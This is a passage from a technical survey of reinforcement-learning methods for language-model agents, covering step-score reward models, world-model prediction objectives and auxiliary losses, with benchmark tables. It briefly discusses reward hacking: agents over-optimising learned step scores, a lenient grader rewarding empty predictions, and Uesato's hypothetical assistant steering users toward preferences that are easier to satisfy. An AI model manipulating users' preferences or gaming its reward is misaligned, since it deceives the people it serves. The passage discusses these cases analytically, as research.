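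Training on a value model can even be worse than training on results. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained question-answering agents on three datasets, with two base models for each. AgentPRM, a value model that stayed fixed during training, did worse than the outcome-only method Search-R1 in five of the six comparisons. The ARCO method instead writes criteria for each action, scores the action against them and updates the scorer along with the agent. It beat the best outcome-only method in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. With 500 test questions per dataset, each gain is small enough to be chance, though their consistency is encouraging.

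If a program can solve the task exactly, it can also label the steps. Pisano and Navigli used a planning program to label about a million steps in puzzles and delivery problems. An impossible action scores 0, one that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, and an optimal one scores 1. These labels are precise and easy to produce, but few real tasks have the complete set of rules a planner needs.

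### Scores from a model that has already been trained

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from two versions of a language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Their score, the progress advantage, is

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the earlier one and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. If training doubled an action's probability, the score is $0.69\beta$, and if training halved it, the score is $-0.69\beta$.

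This is DPO's ratio applied to single actions. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies an action's reference probability by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage, so $\beta$ times the log of the ratio equals $A$. Because the advantage already averages over the environment's possible responses, this formula, unlike DPO's formula for whole attempts, stays exact when the same click can lead to different pages.

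Oh and colleagues used the scores to choose one of eight attempts on four tests of tool use, shopping and customer service. With Qwen3.5-9B, average success was 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for choosing at random and 54.9% for choosing with ThinkPRM-14B, a process reward model trained on other reasoning tasks. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have given 67.5%. With the smaller Gemma4-4B, the scores raised success from 33.1% to 38.8%. Most of the gain came from the shopping and airline tests. On AgentDojo, another of the four, both models did better by making one attempt with their most probable output than by choosing among eight.

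The method needs the model that the agent's training started from, which companies often don't release. To measure how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained a small model themselves. In Sokoban, scores based on the exact starting model picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every test puzzle. With a related base model instead, the scores beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. None of these experiments used progress advantage as a training reward, so they don't show how reliable the scores would be if an agent learned to maximise them.

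### Training agents on step scores

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on scores from probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a step is correct. The simplest probes use hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. These work well while all the earlier steps are right, but after a mistake they tend to measure whether a step fits the mistaken history. When the researchers compared steps that continued an error with steps that repaired it, hidden-state probes did no better than chance or ranked the repairs lower. Used as a reward, such a probe could penalize recovering from mistakes, a skill that Zhu and colleagues found outcome training teaches.

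PAIR corrects the hidden-state score with a second classifier based on attention, which reflects the parts of the earlier text the model draws on. The researchers then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two tests of tool use.

| Reward used in training | Success on GTA | Success on ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 13.7% | 38.4% |
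| A potential-based method | 18.6% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini scores every step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

Results on GTA varied by 4 to 6 percentage points between runs, so PAIR's lead over the GPT-4o-mini judge there means little. Its practical advantage is that it needs less computation, because it reuses activity the agent has already computed, whereas the judge needs a separate model call for every step. Part of PAIR's gain also comes from rewarding a step for scoring above the attempt's running average. Success was lower with the raw scores, at 23.0% and 41.5%. The potential-based method did no better than scoring only the final result on GTA, and did worse on ToolBench. This is consistent with a theorem that guarantees the added rewards won't change which behavior is optimal, but doesn't guarantee faster learning.

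Training that maximises learned step scores alone can eventually lower an agent's success rate. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model whose step scores add up to a prediction of the final result, then used those scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop. The average score rose throughout training, but the success rate rose and then fell. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this risk for process reward models in general.

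RSPO therefore uses step scores only for exploration. A copy of the agent trains on them for three updates and then attempts the tasks. Software rescores those attempts by their final results, and the main agent learns from its own attempts and the best of the copy's, which make up an eighth of the training data. On ALFWorld, RSPO raised the small agent's success rate from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO and from 68.0% to 76.6% with PPO. On WebShop, the rate rose from 65.1% to 70.6% with GRPO and from 57.3% to 69.3% with PPO.

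RSPO trains two agents, so some of this gain could come from the extra computation. To check, Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards instead. WebShop success with GRPO was 64.1%, about the same as without RSPO. This suggests that the step scores led to useful attempts that the agent would otherwise have missed. The average gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter agent, perhaps because it already finds a wider range of successful attempts by itself.

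Credit assignment can also improve without a learned scorer. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, uses only outcome rewards but also compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with the small agent, it reached 88.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 74.7% for GRPO with RSPO. GiGPO works best where attempts often return to identical situations, as they do in a simulated house.

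### Using step scores only to allocate attempts

Training methods can also use step scores to choose which attempts to branch and which to stop. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts four attempts at each task. For software repair, a scorer rates the unfinished attempts every 13 steps. The two best each split into two continuations, and the method stops any attempt that scores far below the median or keeps repeating an action. GRPO then trains the agent on all the attempts, including the stopped ones, with the ordinary outcome reward.

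A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.2% for standard GRPO. Branching attempts at random gave 24.8%, so about half of the gain came from branching and half from the scores. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a frozen-lake task, where the scorer could measure the distance to the goal, success rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, while random branching lowered it to 56.3%. The software result is less reliable, because rating attempts every 15 or 20 steps gave 23.4% and 24.6%, no better than random branching. Li and colleagues also compared these settings on the test problems themselves, so 27.2% is probably a little high.

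When learned step scores only guide exploration, a bad scorer can waste attempts or stop a promising one, but it can't make a failed repair count as a success. This makes guiding exploration safer than training on the scores directly when a reliable verifier exists, especially for weaker agents that rarely succeed. Direct training makes more sense when the scores are exact, as in Zhu and colleagues' frozen-lake task, or when a correct result isn't enough, as in a mathematics lesson where the student needs sound reasoning.

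When the two signals conflict, the outcome reward can be the less trustworthy one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no reward for changing what its users will want later. But someone has to understand each action well enough to judge it, which rules out strategies that work for reasons people can't yet follow.

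## Can an agent learn by predicting what its actions will do?

Unlike rewards and step scores, the environment's responses can provide a training signal without anything that tells good work from bad. If an agent enters 31 February as a departure date, the website returns an error message, which can serve as a training target even though nobody labelled it. This is a self-supervised signal, and a model that learns to predict such responses is a world model. In most of the methods below, the agent itself is the world model, so learning to predict the next page updates the same parameters the agent uses to choose a click.

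Predicting what an action will do is a different skill from choosing a good action. Published results from training agents on prediction range from gains of 18 percentage points to an almost complete loss of the ability to act, depending largely on what the agent has to predict and what other training it gets.

### Trying the actions the expert skipped

Zhang and colleagues, who objected that an imitator never observes what follows a non-expert action, collect those observations in a method they call early experience. It starts from ordinary demonstrations and has four steps:

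1. At each recorded situation $s_i$, pick several actions $a_i^j$ that differ from the expert's. The untrained agent proposes them, or software draws them at random from the permitted actions.
2. Carry out each action and record the observation $o_i^j$ that follows.
3. Turn these records into training text, either as predictions or as written reflections.
4. Train the agent on this text and on the expert's actions.

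In the prediction version, the loss is

$$L_{\text{predict}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(o_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

This is the imitation loss with the action moved to the input and the observation as the target. The agent first trains on this loss, using data that includes the expert's transitions, and then switches to imitation. The two stages together use the same number of updates as imitation alone.

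On ALFWorld, trying eight alternative actions at each of 21,031 expert steps produced 189,279 examples, including the expert's own actions. Many are dull, such as examining a desk and reading "Nothing happens". Others contain facts that recordings of successful runs leave out. In a customer-service test, the agent called a function by a slightly wrong name and got back "Unknown action".

Raw observations aren't always good prediction targets. In WebShop, the agent predicted a short summary of the next page. For questions that require a search engine, it predicted a summary of the retrieved documents, because predicting their full text worked less well.

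Like scoring steps by sampled continuations, the method needs an environment that can return to a recorded situation after each trial.

### Explaining why the expert's action was better

In the reflection version, the untrained model reads the expert's action, a few alternatives and the observations that followed each of them. It then writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was preferable. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20, the expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the alternative is a red one for $30. The explanation would point out that the red shirt breaks the budget. Training then minimises

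$$L_{\text{reflect}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i),$$

mixed with the ordinary expert data. The input contains only the situation, so the agent has to learn to produce the reasoning and the expert's action without first trying the alternatives.

The researchers call this "self-reflection", which slightly overstates what the model does, because the prompt specifies which action to defend. The model has to argue against the alternatives even when one would have worked just as well. This may be why reflection worked best with only two to four alternatives per situation, while prediction kept improving with more.

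### Gains over imitation

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in eight environments with three models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both beat imitation with every model in every environment. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. All scores are success rates except SearchQA's, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Task | Imitation | With prediction | With reflection |
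|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated laboratory work | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Itineraries of several days | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Function calls over several turns | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service for a shop | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
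| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Prediction helped most on WebShop, where it added between 4.6 and 18.4 percentage points depending on the model. WebShop's pages change in regular ways, so the agent has consistent patterns to learn. Reflection did best on TravelPlanner, adding 12.8 to 15.0 points, perhaps because an itinerary has to satisfy many constraints at once. On WebArena-Lite, every trained agent still failed more than 90% of the time.

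Early experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, the 8-billion-parameter model did better when trained with early experience and an eighth of the demonstrations than when trained by imitation alone on all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half of the demonstrations to do better. In ALFWorld rooms that differed from the training rooms, prediction raised its success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than in familiar rooms.

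Two comparisons with the same model suggest that the observed consequences matter. In one, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these rationales cut success on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0% and on ALFWorld from 80.5% to 74.2%. In the other, DPO treated the expert's action as preferred and the alternatives as rejected. It reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, better than imitation but worse than early experience. These were its best scores before training collapsed within a few dozen steps. DPO trains the model against every alternative, including any that would have led to the right product, without using the observed results.

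The advantage mostly lasted through later training on outcome rewards. With identical GRPO settings, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at 80.5% on WebShop after imitation, 91.4% after prediction and 89.8% after reflection. Without any supervised stage, it reached 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues write that the lead sometimes narrowed but never reversed. But in their detailed results for MuSiQue, one of four question sets in SearchQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 starting from imitation, 45.9 from prediction and 46.5 from reflection. Averaged over all four sets, early experience was still ahead.

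### Rewarding a prediction for its meaning

Early experience needs an expert to start. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, a method that learns from the agent's own attempts and uses neither demonstrations nor task rewards in its first stage. RWML also scores predictions differently during training.

The loss above rewards exact wording. If the page reads "You arrive at desk 1" and the agent predicts "You are now at the desk", most of the tokens count as errors. RWML lets the agent reason first and then write a prediction $\hat o$ in its own words. An embedding model $E$, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, then compares it with the real observation $o$:

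$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat o), E(o)\big) < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The threshold $\delta$ was 0.2 on ALFWorld. GRPO then trains the agent on this reward, as it would on an outcome reward, using eight predictions per example.

The researchers also removed most of the examples that a briefly trained model could already predict. This filter was essential for the weaker of their two models. About 43% of that model's actions on ALFWorld were invalid, so without the filter it spent much of its training on transitions with nothing to learn, and its success rate fell to 2.9%. Leaving out the filter did little harm with scripted attempts that contained no invalid actions.

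The second test, τ² Bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools. The table gives average success over three runs. The model was Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ² Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Word-for-word prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
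| Task rewards | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Word-for-word prediction, then task rewards | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Imitation | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Imitation with early-experience prediction | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Imitation with early-experience reflection | 83.3% | 45.0% |

RWML more than doubled success on ALFWorld without any information about which attempts had succeeded, but it still scored far below imitation there until the agent also trained on task rewards. The 87.9% score therefore reflects two stages of reinforcement learning, while the 82.5% score reflects a supervised stage with no reinforcement learning after it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% on ALFWorld when reward training followed imitation, and 96.9% when it followed early-experience prediction. These scores aren't strictly comparable with RWML's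 because the setup was different, but they are no reason to discard existing demonstrations.

On τ² Bench, RWML plus task rewards tied with imitation of a much larger model's successful attempts. On the official version of the test, which uses a different simulated customer and allows more steps, RWML alone scored 45.3%. Adding task rewards raised this only to 46.0%, about level with imitation at 46.3%.

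The agent's predictions improved. Two people judged whether each prediction contained everything critical to the task, without knowing which model had written it. The share that met this standard rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ² Bench. Invalid tool calls on τ² Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8% of all calls.

Results depended heavily on the grader. When a 235-billion-parameter language model scored the predictions and could give partial credit, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, because the model gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. Embeddings barely change when a field is missing from a tool's structured output, so the researchers rewarded overlapping words for those outputs instead. Using embeddings alone lowered the final score on τ² Bench from 43.7% to 40.2%.

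### A reproduction with much smaller gains

The last three rows of the table come from a reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Adding prediction to imitation raised the ALFWorld score by 0.6 points, and adding reflection raised it by 0.8. Both gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of about 4 to 7 points for the same model, depending on the rooms.

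Most of the difference comes from the imitation baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, imitation reached 78.1% in familiar rooms and 64.1% in unfamiliar ones. In the reproduction it reached 84.9% and 77.6%, higher than either early-experience method had scored originally. Early experience also did better than in the original experiments, but it had less room to improve on imitation. Better-tuned imitation alone might therefore have produced some of the benefit originally reported for early experience.

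The reproduction wasn't exact. It mixed the prediction data with the expert data instead of training on them in turn, and GPT-4o wrote the reflections because the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't write coherent ones. The average is small, but it includes a gain of 4.7 points for reflection in unfamiliar rooms, where Zhang and colleagues had also found larger gains. The researchers who ran the reproduction also had a competing method to promote. *From Word to World* (2025), by another group, reports consistent gains on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld when early experience comes before reinforcement learning.

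### Prediction without demonstrations

The 2.8% in the table is a more serious problem. The agent with that score was trained on the same transitions as RWML, but to predict the exact text of the next observation, and it did worse than an agent with no training at all. Its score on a general-knowledge test also fell from 77.3 to 67.2, while RWML lowered it to 74.9.

Early experience avoids this because imitation follows the prediction stage. After thousands of updates on writing observations without any reasoning, a model may stop reasoning before it chooses an action, and demonstrations can restore that behavior. Restoring it with reward training is harder. If an agent succeeds on 2.8% of its attempts at every task, only about 20% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so GRPO usually has no successes to compare with failures. At a 32.6% success rate, 96% of groups contain at least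 one success.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with and without a small imitation stage of 32 demonstrations. It also tried a different prediction target, called agent-authored. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) repeated the RWML experiments, but it shares authors with the original paper, so it is not an independent replication. The table compares final success on ALFWorld after task-reward training.

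| Experiment | No prediction stage | After word-for-word prediction | After an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, 7B model | 81.0% | 80.4% | 87.9% (RWML) |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B model | 78.3% | 60.8% | 84.4% (RWML) |
| Cai and colleagues, 1.5B model | 71.6% | 13.2% | 70.6% (agent-authored) |
| The same model with 32 demonstrations | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% (agent-authored) |
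| 7B model with 32 demonstrations | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% (agent-authored) |

Word-for-word prediction never helped on ALFWorld without demonstrations, and the harm ranged from negligible to nearly total. It helped slightly when only 32 demonstrations were added between prediction and reward training. The effect also depended on model size. Before any reward training, prediction followed by those 32 demonstrations lowered the small model's success rate from 12.0% to 3.1% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 28.4% to 49.6%.

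Xu and colleagues also examined how much of RWML's effect remains after reward training. Reward training alone made the model worse at predicting observations, but a model that had gone through RWML first kept most of its improvement. It also encountered more distinct observations per attempt, 9.7 compared with 8.1, in about the same number of turns. They compared the changes to the models' weights and found that prediction training and reward training rely on many of the same input features but alter mostly different outputs. This may be why reward training doesn't erase the effects of RWML, though they present it as a correlation.

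### Wrong targets that also work

RWML's gain before reward training suggests that knowing what actions do makes an agent better at choosing them. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately wrong training signals. In one condition, they scored each prediction against a real observation from a different transition. In another, they ignored the prediction and gave a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. The prompt, algorithm and number of training steps also stayed the same.

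| Training on ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent much worse at predicting but lowered its success rate by less than 3 points. Training on coin flips reproduced nearly three quarters of the gain. When the prompt didn't list the available commands, true observations gave the lowest success rate, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips.

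All three kinds of training made the agent compare more candidate actions before choosing and repeat itself less. The untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps in loops, while the agent trained with coin-flip rewards spent 1.9%. The effect of coin-flip rewards is surprising because a reward unrelated to the output gives a policy gradient that averages zero. The change presumably comes from other parts of the procedure, such as clipping, or from the noise in the updates.

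RWML's own control rewarded any correctly formatted prediction and reached only 15.1% on ALFWorld. Differences in reward within groups could reconcile this with the coin-flip result. Once all eight outputs in a group have the right format, they earn the same reward, and GRPO has no signal left. Coin flips keep producing different rewards within groups, so training continues. If this explanation is right, the format control removed most of the training along with the prediction target, so it can't separate their effects.

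Che and colleagues' result also has limits. Training on true observations raised prediction accuracy by only 11 points, so the agent had little extra knowledge to use. All these scores were also measured before any task reward, which leaves open whether correct predictions matter more for the 87.9% that RWML reached afterwards. Still, the controls make it hard to credit prediction for an improvement just because it followed prediction training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains on single-turn prediction and reports gains on seven tests, including multi-turn tasks with tools. It attributes these gains to the agent simulating consequences before it acts. Training on mismatched targets would be a good test of that explanation.

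### What a useful prediction contains

Suppose an agent enters an invalid date and the next page has 400 tokens, five of which describe the error. The word-for-word loss sums over all 400, so the agent can achieve most of the reduction in loss by learning to predict the menu and the footer. But it needs to learn the five error tokens, as well as something the page may not state, such as the rule that return dates must come after departure dates.

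Cai and colleagues build their agent-authored targets around what the agent needs to know before it acts. In each situation, the agent first writes three beliefs about how the environment works and three questions whose answers could change its next action. Software finds three relevant records for each of these in a pool of past transitions. A 30-billion-parameter model then writes a paragraph that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions where the records allow. With $y_t$ as that paragraph and $s_t$ as the situation, the agent trains on

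$$L_{\text{authored}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

In one ALFWorld example, the agent stands at a closed microwave with a cup to heat. The next observation is only that the agent heats the cup. According to the authored paragraph, the microwave doesn't have to be open and the cup stays in the agent's hand, so the agent can skip several commands. In a WebShop example, the shopper has asked for a medium in a particular colour. In the summary of the next page, both options appear to be already selected. According to the authored paragraph, a search never selects them, and the agent has to click each one before buying.

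These targets worked better than word-for-word prediction in both environments, even when Cai and colleagues matched the number of training tokens. To find out which parts of the targets helped, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on several kinds of target. After each kind, they trained it on the 32 demonstrations, without reward training.

| Target | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction stage | 12.0% | 4.2% |
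| Word-for-word on ALFWorld, page summaries on WebShop | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Only what changed after the action (one run) | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning without any observed transitions | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| A lesson written from the transitions with hindsight | 20.8% | 6.2% |
| Agent-authored, without the beliefs and questions | 18.0% | 7.0% |
| Agent-authored, without the retrieved records | 19.3% | 7.5% |
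| Agent-authored | 24.7% | 10.7% |

Reducing the target to what changed in an observation wasn't enough. The better targets explain how the environment works and draw on more than one transition. Part of their advantage may come from the larger model that writes them, though less on ALFWorld than on WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter agent reached 52.3% on ALFWorld when it wrote its own targets, compared with 53.4% with targets from the larger model and 49.6% with word-for-word prediction. On WebShop, the figures were 13.0%, 16.3% and 9.1%. The written targets weren't always right. A majority vote of three language models found that the records supported 80% of a sample, and people who checked a smaller sample put the figure at 70%.

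An agent can also tie its predictions to its decisions by predicting while it chooses an action. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), the agent first learns from its own experience to predict the next state as part of its reasoning before it acts. It is then trained further with reinforcement learning.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measures how good a prediction has to be. In text games, a world model predicted the result of each candidate action, a critic estimated the value of each result, and the agent took the action with the highest value. The agent succeeded 66.4% of the time, 9.5 percentage points more than with a majority vote among its proposals. With real results in place of predictions, it succeeded 70.4% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the world model didn't supply the list of actions available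 next. When the critic didn't see this list, success was only 65.3% even with real observations. With predictions from an untrained model, the agent still succeeded 61.7% of the time. The predictions only had to be accurate enough for the critic to rank the best action first, and a rough description of the next situation is often enough for that.

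## Does it help to train prediction and reward together?

Early experience and RWML teach an agent to predict first and to earn rewards afterwards. An agent can also learn both in every training update, if its designers add a second objective, the auxiliary loss, to the main one:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second task counts. This task is included in the hope that learning it improves the parts of the model that both tasks share. The agent's answers to it aren't needed after training.

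Suppose a booking site returns an error whenever the return date is blank. To predict the error, the model has to represent the fact that the date is blank, and it can use the same information to choose its next click. Reward training could teach this too, but it depends on successful bookings, which may be rare.

The second task can also get in the way. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss and $h$ the gradient of the auxiliary loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the main loss by about

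$$-\eta\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g\cdot h\right).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, $g\cdot h$ is positive and the auxiliary task speeds up the main one. If they conflict, the auxiliary task slows progress on the main task, and a large enough $\lambda$ reverses that progress. When successes are rare, $g$ tends to be small, so the auxiliary task has the most influence then, whether it helps or hurts.

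The language-model experiments on this question use small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The results may not hold for much larger models, which probably predict better before any agent training.

### Extra tasks for a game-playing agent

The idea is older than language-model agents. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent at DeepMind called UNREAL, which learned video games from screen images. Its main training method used a policy and a critic, as PPO does. UNREAL had three extra tasks:

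- **Pixel control.** For each cell of a 20-by-20 grid on the screen, the agent learns which actions would change the pixels most. It never acts on these 400 policies, which serve only to train the shared layers.
- **Reward prediction.** From three consecutive frames, the agent predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples contain a reward, although rewards are rare in play.
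- **Value replay.** The critic trains again on recent experience.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game of mazes and laser tag, UNREAL averaged 87% of a human expert's score, compared with 54% for the original agent. On average, it matched the original agent's best score in a tenth of the steps. Across 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human score, but its median was 250%, because very high scores in a few games pull up the mean. These figures come from the best three runs in a search over training settings.

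The choice of extra task mattered. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues replaced pixel control with reconstructing the screen image. The agent learned faster at first than one with no extra task, but finished with lower scores. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction makes the agent learn too much about irrelevant scenery and too little about the rewarding objects, which are rarely visible. Word-for-word prediction of a web page has the same weakness when most of the page is menu and footer.

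### Learning from terminal output

A terminal is a text window in which a user types commands to a computer. When an agent works in one, each attempt produces a transcript in which commands alternate with the terminal's output. GRPO runs the whole transcript through the model but trains it only on the tokens the agent wrote. The output serves only as context for the next command, even when a failed attempt is full of informative error messages.

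Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a prediction loss on the output from the same attempt:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is a token of the transcript and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. $O$ contains every token the environment returned, and $O'$ contains only command output. $O'$ leaves out the warnings that the training software adds after a badly formatted command, because the model memorised them within about 60 rounds.

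Suppose the agent runs a script and the terminal prints an error saying that `data.csv` doesn't exist. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the command depending on how the whole attempt turned out. ECHO's second term raises the probability of that error message given the command, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Both terms use probabilities the model has already computed, so ECHO needs no extra attempts and very little extra computation.

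The researchers trained three starting models for 500 rounds on 8,770 terminal tasks, with 16 attempts per task. One of the three had already been trained to imitate about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The table shows success rates on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on two public tests.

| Starting model | Further training | Held-out tasks | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
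|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 34.2% | 4.9% | 1.57% |
| | GRPO | 54.9% | 9.5% | 2.70% |
| | ECHO | 63.7% | 11.4% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after 15,000 demonstrations | None | 38.5% | 6.0% | 5.62% |
| | GRPO | 63.5% | 11.6% | 7.64% |
| | ECHO | 73.1% | 12.9% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 35.3% | 5.7% | 4.27% |
| | GRPO | 60.3% | 9.8% | 5.17% |
| | ECHO | 65.0% | 15.1% | 10.79% |

ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score on TerminalBench-2.0 for the two models trained without demonstrations, but the number of successes was small. Each model made 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 23 times with ECHO and 12 times with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 48 times with ECHO and 23 times with GRPO. Those 48 successes were the best result, and they still meant failing almost 90% of attempts. When training started from the expert-trained model,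 ECHO led to 35 successes and GRPO to 34.

The models became better at predicting. On transcripts from a larger model, the 14-billion-parameter model's average loss per output token fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for tasks like those in training. GRPO alone barely changed the loss. The loss fell by a smaller amount on less familiar tasks, from 0.39 to 0.31 on one set.

### Prediction compared with 15,000 demonstrations

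In the same table, the plain 8-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO scored 63.7% on the held-out tasks and 11.4% on TBLite. The model that imitated the demonstrations and then trained with GRPO scored 63.5% and 11.6%. On these tests, predicting terminal output therefore provided nearly all the benefit of the demonstrations.

On TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO scored 2.70% without demonstrations and 7.64% with them. ECHO without demonstrations scored 5.17%, which closed half of that gap. Imitation without reinforcement learning scored 5.62%, two more successes than ECHO. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that prediction teaches an agent how a terminal behaves, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop. Prediction and demonstrations also work together, since ECHO raised the expert-trained model's score on the held-out tasks from 63.5% to 73.1%.

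### Too much weight on prediction

ECHO's results depend on keeping the weight $\lambda$ small. Values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked, and the reported experiments use 0.05. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

This collapse is surprising, because the prediction loss doesn't directly reward commands for having predictable results. It only adjusts the forecast of whatever output appears. But the same parameters also choose the commands, so a large prediction update also changes the agent's behaviour. While an agent explores an unfamiliar program, it keeps getting output it can't predict, and the resulting updates keep changing its policy. If it lists the same folder repeatedly instead, it soon predicts the listing perfectly and those changes stop. If all its attempts then fail,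 GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures, so the reward can't correct this behaviour. This is probably why weighting prediction heavily favours dull attempts.

The reward may matter less once an agent is competent. Shrivastava and colleagues continued training their strongest 8-billion-parameter model on prediction alone, with no verifier. Its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on the held-out tasks. On a set of Python tasks, it rose by 10 points from about 11%, provided the training data included only attempts with valid commands. On TBLite, it fell by 3.9 points. They think this is because Python errors make the next action clearer than TBLite's output does. These figures are the best results during each run, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

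### Choosing what to predict

A WebShop results page contains product codes such as "B07DKGJR74", which no agent could work out from its search query. Ordinary prediction loss produces its largest gradients on these tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score in the output layer has size $1-p$, which is almost 1 for a code the model can't guess.

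Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, also train prediction and reward together, but they change the prediction loss in three ways:

1. They keep only the 75% of steps at which the agent was least certain which action to take, because the consequences of a routine action teach it little.
2. They replace the usual loss $-\log p$ with $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$ that is 0.09, and for a token with a probability of one in a million it is practically zero. They also drop any token whose probability already exceeds 0.2, so that the model doesn't memorise incidental wording.
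3. They multiply the loss for each group of attempts by 1 minus the group's average reward, as a fraction of the maximum. A group with two successes in eight gets a weight of about 0.75, and a group that always succeeds gets 0.

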